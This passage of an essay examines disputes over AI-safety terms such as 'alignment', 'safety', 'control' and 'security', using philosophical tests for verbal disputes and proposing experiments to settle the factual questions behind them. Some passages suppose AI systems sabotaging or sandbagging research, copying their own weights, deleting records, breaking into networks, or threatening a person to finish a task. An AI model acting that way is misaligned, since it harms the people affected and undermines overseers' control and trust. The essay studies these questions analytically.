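NIST also controls how members describe the consortium, so officials do think the words matter, at least for public relations. The amended agreement gives members set wording, which describes them as helping to promote "innovative and secure development and use of AI". They may share NIST's announcements but shouldn't make other public statements about the consortium, and they have to clear opinion pieces with the agency first.

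In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which had first met in San Francisco a year earlier, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its British and American members had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The new name describes a method instead of an outcome. This is useful because governments that disagree about whether discrimination is a safety problem can still agree on how to run a test, but it leaves the purpose of the tests unspecified.

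### What agreeing on terms might be worth

Gekker and colleagues believe that confusion about terms wastes time and money. They argue that without a common language, funders, researchers and policymakers may miss chances to work together, and public debate may suffer. Clarifying the terminology came ninth in their list of the most cost-effective priorities for AI security.

That ranking depends on a formula. Workshop participants rated each proposal's importance from 1 to 5, other experts estimated the effort it would take, and researchers counted the existing projects with the same aim. Then

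cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

Adding 1 to the number of existing projects splits the credit equally between them and the proposed new one. A cheap proposal that few existing projects address can therefore do well. A national strategy to deter the theft of AI systems scored 46.89 for importance and terminology scored 15.20, but terminology scored higher on cost-effectiveness, 0.51 to 0.18. The top proposal on this list, an online hub for security resources, scored 8.75 for importance.

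Terminology ranked tenth by raw score. It is ninth in the published table because the table leaves out a proposal for auditing AI companies, which already appeared among the ten most important priorities.

The importance scores are also very sensitive to individual opinions. Gekker and colleagues converted the ratings from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions they had given the participants. The published average and spread for terminology fit one pattern of votes, in which ten people rated it. One gave it a 5, five gave it a 4, two gave it a 3 and two gave it a 2:

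(1 × 100 + 5 × 10 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 15.2

If the person who gave terminology a 5 had given it a 4, the average would have been 6.2 and the cost-effectiveness about 0.21, and terminology would have dropped out of the top ten. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that small groups and the stretched scale make the results sensitive to changes like this. The ninth place is best understood as the view of a few well-informed people that the work would be cheap and moderately useful.

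The agenda gives reasons to expect that confusion over terms is harmful, but it doesn't measure the harm. Some of the projects it proposes would help do so, such as surveying how people in different fields use the words, checking AI laws for ambiguous terms, and testing whether a new set of definitions improves anyone's understanding. Gekker and colleagues also warn that standardising the terms too early could suppress useful differences in approach while the field is changing quickly.

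## Whether the disagreements are about words or about facts

Agreeing on terms would help settle disputes about terms, but not disputes about what AI will do or what matters most. Philosophers have a simple test for telling these kinds of dispute apart, and it works fairly well on the disputes about AI.

### Taking the word away

William James gives a standard example of a dispute about words. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk always stays between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west in turn, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. People who see both meanings have nothing left to argue about.

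The philosopher David Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. He tests for this in three steps:

1. Ban the word.
2. Look for a claim, in the words that remain, that the parties still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute was at least partly about something else. If there isn't, it was probably verbal.

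Roughly, a disagreement is part of the original dispute if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to agree on the original claim too. Two people who argue over whether a man is a murderer usually disagree about what he did, and they can state that disagreement without the word "murderer". People who argue over whether Pluto is a planet mostly agree about its size and orbit. They may disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition, but Chalmers doesn't count that as part of the dispute, because it affects the answer only through the meaning of "planet".

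The test has limits. A restated claim may contain another disputed word, and then the parties have to repeat the test. A few words, perhaps including "good", may be too basic to replace, so people who can't restate their disagreement about good outcomes might still have a real one. The result also depends on who is arguing, since the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* points out that calling a careful philosophical debate merely verbal implies that the participants are arguing pointlessly, which would be unexpected and so takes a lot of proof.

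The flooded data centre is an easy case. Khlaaf would count it as a security failure and Lin and colleagues would not, but if they avoided the word "security", both would say that water ruined the machines, that nobody meant it to, and that the building needed better flood defences.

### Arguing over how to use a word

Some people know they mean different things by a word and still have good reason to keep arguing. In *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) describe two cooks who have tasted the same chili. One says it's spicy and the other says it isn't. They agree on how hot it tastes, but if they agree to call it spicy, they won't add more chillies. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute over how to use a word, which the speakers carry on by using the word.

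Their more serious example is torture, which the United Nations defines as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to punish someone or get information. The US Justice Department once required pain as severe as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important bodily function. If one official calls waterboarding torture under the first definition and another denies it under the second, they can both be right. They still disagree about which definition the law should use, and prisoners have a lot at stake in the answer.

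Plunkett and Sundell also separate the topic of such a dispute from people's reasons for having it. Callers to a sports programme once argued over whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of great athletes. The topic was how to use "athlete", but the callers may have cared because they disagreed about whether horses deserve that kind of praise. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. An argument over the word "safety" is therefore not enough to show that the people arguing have different values.

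People can also revise a concept on purpose. Cappelen (2018), in *Conceptual Engineering*, argues for doing so on the general ground that any word could have had many slightly different meanings, and there is little reason to think it ended up with the best one for a given purpose. In the approach associated with Sally Haslanger, who has proposed new meanings for terms of race and gender, one first works out what a concept ought to do for people and then redesigns it to do that. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explicitly apply this method to "AI safety". Christiano did something similar when he narrowed "alignment" to the problem he wanted a word for, though he didn't call it conceptual engineering.

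Anyone who revises a concept has to decide whether to keep the old word. Chalmers counts both choices as conceptual engineering in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* A new word avoids confusion but loses the old one's influence. Cappelen imagines offering same-sex couples all the rights of marriage on condition that they call themselves "zwagglebuggled". Many would refuse, because the word "marriage" matters to them as well as the rights.

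"Alignment" has some of the same appeal. "Intent alignment" and "AI existential safety" are clearer, but people keep competing for the short names, which sound as if they cover the whole problem. Cappelen is fairly relaxed about changes of meaning, because people who use a word in slightly different senses can still be discussing the same topic. If two people call Jill smart by somewhat different standards, a third can truthfully report that they said the same thing. This is more worrying with alignment, because a journalist may report that two researchers agree it is going well when one is talking about obedient chatbots and the other about humanity's future. Chalmers calls this verbal agreement, and it can be harder to notice than a verbal dispute because nobody is arguing.

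### Five disputes without their key words

The table restates both sides of five disputes about AI. Few people hold either position quite so bluntly.

| Dispute | One side | The other side |
|---|---|---|
| Broad or narrow alignment | An AI that tries to do what its operator wants is unlikely to cause a disaster, so people should solve that problem first | An AI that means well could still cause disasters just as bad, so people should work on those now too |
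| Whether control is part of alignment | Some measures change what an AI aims at, and others limit the harm it can do | The same |
| Whether safety covers everyday harms | People who study biased hiring and people who study extinction should share teams, journals and influence | Research on extinction needs experts and money of its own |
| Whether a hostile AI is a security matter | Companies should guard against their own AI agents much as they guard against intruders | Companies should treat a hostile agent mainly as a faulty product and repair it |
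| Whether structural risks belong to developers | No developer can prevent these harms by changing its own systems, so other institutions must act | Developers help to cause these harms and could do a lot to reduce them |

Only the dispute about control disappears completely.

### Whether good motives prevent the worst mistakes

Christiano and Dai agree that an AI with good intentions could ruin the future, and they roughly agree on how many people should work on each kind of problem, so they don't need to decide which kind is really alignment. The remaining question is factual: whether an AI's motives can be separated from its competence, so that getting the motives right would remove most of the danger. Shah thinks it would, and Dai doubts it.

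Researchers could test this on systems that pass the apples-and-oranges check, meaning they change their plans when they learn what their operator really wants. The researchers would give each system simulated tasks in which the obvious plan has a terrible side effect that the operator hasn't thought of. If more capable systems cause fewer disasters, because they notice the problem or stop to ask, that supports Shah, and if they cause more, that supports Dai.

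The researchers would have to count disasters as well as measure error rates. Suppose a weak system tries ten drastic plans in a year and gets one in ten wrong, while a strong one tries 1,000 and gets one in 200 wrong. The strong system's error rate is 20 times lower, but it causes five disasters in the year and the weak one causes one.

The experiment also assumes that people can tell a bad motive from a lack of ability. One could test this too, by giving several researchers full records of the same failures and asking each whether motive or ability was to blame. The distinction is usable if they mostly agree. But if they split, as Shah and Dai did over the well-meaning imitation that consulted a dangerous question-answering system, a plan to fix motives first has no clear point at which the motives count as fixed.

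Dai's worry about corrupted values is harder to test. Someone could compare people who rely on an AI for moral advice with people who don't, and find that their opinions have diverged. But deciding whether the change was corruption or progress requires a view about which opinions are better.

### Whether early AI will sabotage research or just get it wrong

Christiano treats alignment as part of control, and the MIRI insider counts some limits on an AI's abilities as alignment. If they couldn't use the words "alignment" and "control", they would describe what each measure does in the same way. Li and colleagues' claim that people need a way to stop even a well-behaved system can still be stated without those words, but neither Christiano nor the insider has to deny it.

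Wentworth and Shlegeris disagree about whether the bigger danger from early AI is scheming or slop (research that looks right but isn't). This disagreement is factual, but by Chalmers's standard it is separate from the dispute over whether control is part of alignment, because they could settle it and still classify control either way.

An experiment could help settle it. Examiners could choose research problems that they can mark but that the AI's overseers can't. The AI would do some problems believing that its answers will determine how developers train its successor, and others believing that nothing depends on them. If it does well only when nothing depends on the answer, it is probably holding back or sabotaging the work. If it is equally wrong in both cases, and just as confident, slop is the better explanation. The experiment could fail if the model sees through the set-up. Problems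 with known answers may also be easier than aligning a superintelligence, so a good result wouldn't show that Wentworth's worry is unfounded.

### Whether the same methods prevent small and large harms

Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that their arguments apply to any attempt to set up a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever it is called, so banning the word "safety" would not satisfy them. They also want changes to the work itself. They don't want AI companies to have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They want people who study toxic language to follow research on what happens inside models, and people who study deception by AI to learn from research on misinformation.

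These recommendations make most sense if the same methods prevent small and large harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think it plausible that people with broader expertise, including in how society uses technology, would produce new ideas about catastrophes too. Critch and Krueger warn that today's techniques may not keep working on more powerful systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also note that ways of overseeing models that produce only text might not work on other models, and that discoveries about the inside of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, might not apply to later designs. They use this uncertainty to argue against making safety researchers promise future benefits, but it also gives some support to people who want a separate budget for studying which methods will still work on later systems.

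Researchers with 20 methods for reducing biased or hateful output could rank them by how well they work on one generation of models, then rank them again by how well they prevent deception and sabotage in the next generation. If the two rankings are similar, separate teams are probably duplicating work. If the rankings are unrelated, being good at preventing small harms doesn't make someone more likely to know how to prevent large ones.

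Even a match would be evidence only about the next generation. Nobody can run the experiment on a system that could end civilisation, so people who disagree about extinction may still disagree however well the experiment turns out.

### Whether defences against people stop AI agents

The dispute about hostile AI shows why we sometimes need to ban more than one word. *Disentangling AI Alignment* (Baum, 2025) defines AI security as robustness against malicious external influences, but "external" could mean outside the model or outside the company. An employee who tampers with the training data is outside the model but inside the company, while an agent that copies its own weights without being told to is inside both. Once people describe who did what, they rarely disagree about the facts of an incident.

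People who define these terms differently may also disagree about what to do next. One factual question is whether defences designed for human intruders also work against AI agents. A company could test this by hiring people to break into a test network, starting with an ordinary employee's access, and then giving AI agents the same access and a task that the defences block. Its existing security methods are mostly enough if the same repairs would have stopped both, but it needs new ones if the agents get in through gaps that no person found.

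The other factual question is whether repairing the agent works. Developers could test this by retraining agents that have attacked other systems and then putting them in settings unlike any in the retraining. If the attacks stop everywhere, it is reasonable to treat the agent as a faulty product. If they stop only in settings like those in the retraining, developers will also have to keep treating the agent as an intruder.

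Chalmers points out that laws and contracts can make a verbal question important. Suppose a hospital's insurance covers "security incidents" and the hospital's own AI agent deletes the patient records. The hospital and the insurer may agree on everything that happened and still go to court over whether it was a security incident. They can't settle the dispute by dropping the term, because it is in the contract.

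### Whether obedient systems are enough when they compete

The table's two statements about structural risks can both be true. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "belong", which can mean that developers are able to solve the problem or that they have a duty to try.

One factual question is whether it is enough for each AI system to obey its operator when many of them compete. A city could test this on a small scale by randomly assigning some districts to one firm's delivery robots and others to ten firms' robots, all equally obedient. If there are more jams and injuries where the firms compete, obedience isn't enough, and the difference shows how much other rules would have to fix. The results may not apply to the world economy, but the same comparison could use trading or purchasing agents in a simulated market.

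It also matters how competitors react when one developer holds back, for example by adopting an expensive safeguard. If they copy it, a single company can improve the whole industry. If they ignore it and take the developer's customers, Google DeepMind is right that the problem needs new norms or institutions. Researchers could test this by comparing competitors' release dates and safeguards before and after the change, preferably across many such changes, since any one company may have had other reasons for acting.

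Google DeepMind also assumes that structural causes act slowly enough for people to respond. Researchers could check this by recording when a trend, such as AI systems taking over major corporate decisions, first becomes measurable and how long governments then take to respond.

### What observations can't settle

Suppose all these experiments had clear results. People would still disagree about several questions of value:

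- Whose idea of a good outcome counts? It might be the operator's, everybody's, or also that of AI systems if they turn out to have interests.
- How should people weigh a small harm that is certain against a tiny chance of extinction?
- What does a company owe for harm that it helped to cause but couldn't have prevented alone, or that its AI did against its wishes?
- Who should decide which problems come first?

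Even with exact figures, people who understand the word "safety" can still disagree about how to weigh different harms. Suppose a foundation knows that a grant for checking hiring systems would save 1,000 people from unfair rejection, and that a second grant of the same size would instead cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion. With about eight billion people alive, the second grant would save eight lives on average. Some people would choose it for that reason. Others would choose the first grant because the 1,000 people are certain to benefit, while the second will almost certainly save no one. Anyone who also counts the people who would be born in later centuries will think the second grant is worth far more than eight lives.

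This makes it harder to avoid the question of who decides. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would consult experts according to how much they know about preventing harm. That is sensible for questions like whether a method works on the next generation of models, but someone can know how to prevent two harms without knowing which is worse. Habli's proposal to involve the people affected, or representatives they trust, seems better suited to deciding that. It is least helpful for extinction, where the people affected include everyone alive and, on some views, many who don't exist yet.

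A dispute that seems to be about words can also be about values. Someone who agrees with an opponent on every fact about biased hiring systems, but still insists on calling them a safety issue, may be trying to get them the attention that "safety" attracts. Plunkett and Sundell would see this as a genuine disagreement, and they are probably right. But arguing directly about how much attention bias deserves would be quicker.

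### Several dimensions instead of one label

Baum would stop using "aligned" as a single label. In one of his examples, philosophers discover the true theory of morality, everyone accepts it, and developers build it into their AI systems. A family then sends its AI to do the weekly shopping, but it leaves to build wells and weave mosquito nets and never comes back, because under the theory an AI should help those in greatest need before it runs errands for the comfortable. Even complete moral agreement wouldn't settle what people want from AI, because they also want it to run their errands.

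Baum describes alignment along three dimensions. The *aim* is the kind of standard that applies, such as safety, ethics, the law or the user's intentions. The *scope* is either the outcome or how the AI achieved it (the execution). The *constituency* is whoever's norms count, which may be one person or a whole society.

In another example, Peter asks his AI assistant, Adam, to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant for their anniversary. Adam gets the table, as Peter wanted, but may have done so by threatening the shift manager. If Peter doesn't mind, Adam has met Peter's standards for both outcome and execution while seriously violating everyone else's.

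Within each aim, somebody also has to choose a particular standard, such as one moral theory or one country's laws. The AI is then more aligned when a larger share of its behaviour, across all relevant situations, is consistent with that standard.

Suppose the courier firm says of the agent that directs its robots, "this model is aligned", and a city official says that it isn't. In 1,000 trial deliveries, the parcel reached the right person 980 times, but the robot kept to the city's pavement rules all the way only 900 times. In Baum's terms, they are making different claims:

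| | The firm | The city official |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Doing what the operator wants | Obeying the law |
| Standard | The firm's delivery instructions | The city's pavement rules |
| Scope | Outcome | Execution |
| Whose norms count | The firm's | The city's |
| Result | 98% | 90% |

The firm's sentence becomes "In 98% of trial deliveries, this model achieved the result that our delivery instructions call for." The official can accept that and reply, "In 10% of them, it broke our pavement rules on the way." They are no longer arguing about words and can discuss whether 10% is too much. The longer sentence also makes it easier to see what is missing, such as whether the trials included snow.

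These distinctions help, but four aims, two scopes and two kinds of constituency already give 16 combinations before anyone chooses a standard. Few people will go through them all in conversation, and a company can publish only the results that flatter it. Baum's definition of safety makes this easy, because it covers only harmful malfunctions. He accepts that an AI which terrorists use to attack critical infrastructure could be perfectly safe as long as it works as they intend. Its manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as safe and leave out the result for ethics.

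The scheme also has no clear place for what an AI is trying to do. Baum's example of failing to follow a user's intentions is an AI that brings home carrots instead of crackers. Like the AI that bought apples, it could still be aligned by Christiano's definition. Baum says that ethical alignment includes how an AI makes decisions and why it does what it does, so motives could perhaps fit under execution. But his formal definition counts only behaviour, so it does little to settle the dispute between Christiano and Dai.

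Measuring alignment as the proportion of behaviour that meets a standard also ignores how bad the failures are. One robot might deliver a parcel late once in 1,000 trips, and another might drive into a crowd just as often. If each trip counts as one piece of behaviour and both failures breach the same standard, the two robots are equally aligned by this measure. Baum also defines alignment for one agent at a time, so ten robots could each score well and still block the pavement together.

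The extra words are worth including in a contract, a safety test or a developer's public claim, provided that somebody also adds how severe the failures are. In ordinary conversation, it may be enough to say which standard the model met and who chose it. Neither version settles what to do when standards conflict, and Baum suspects that some standards are impossible for any system to meet together. If the firm promises delivery in 20 minutes and the robot can do it only by breaking the city's speed limit, somebody still has to choose between the deadline and the speed limit.
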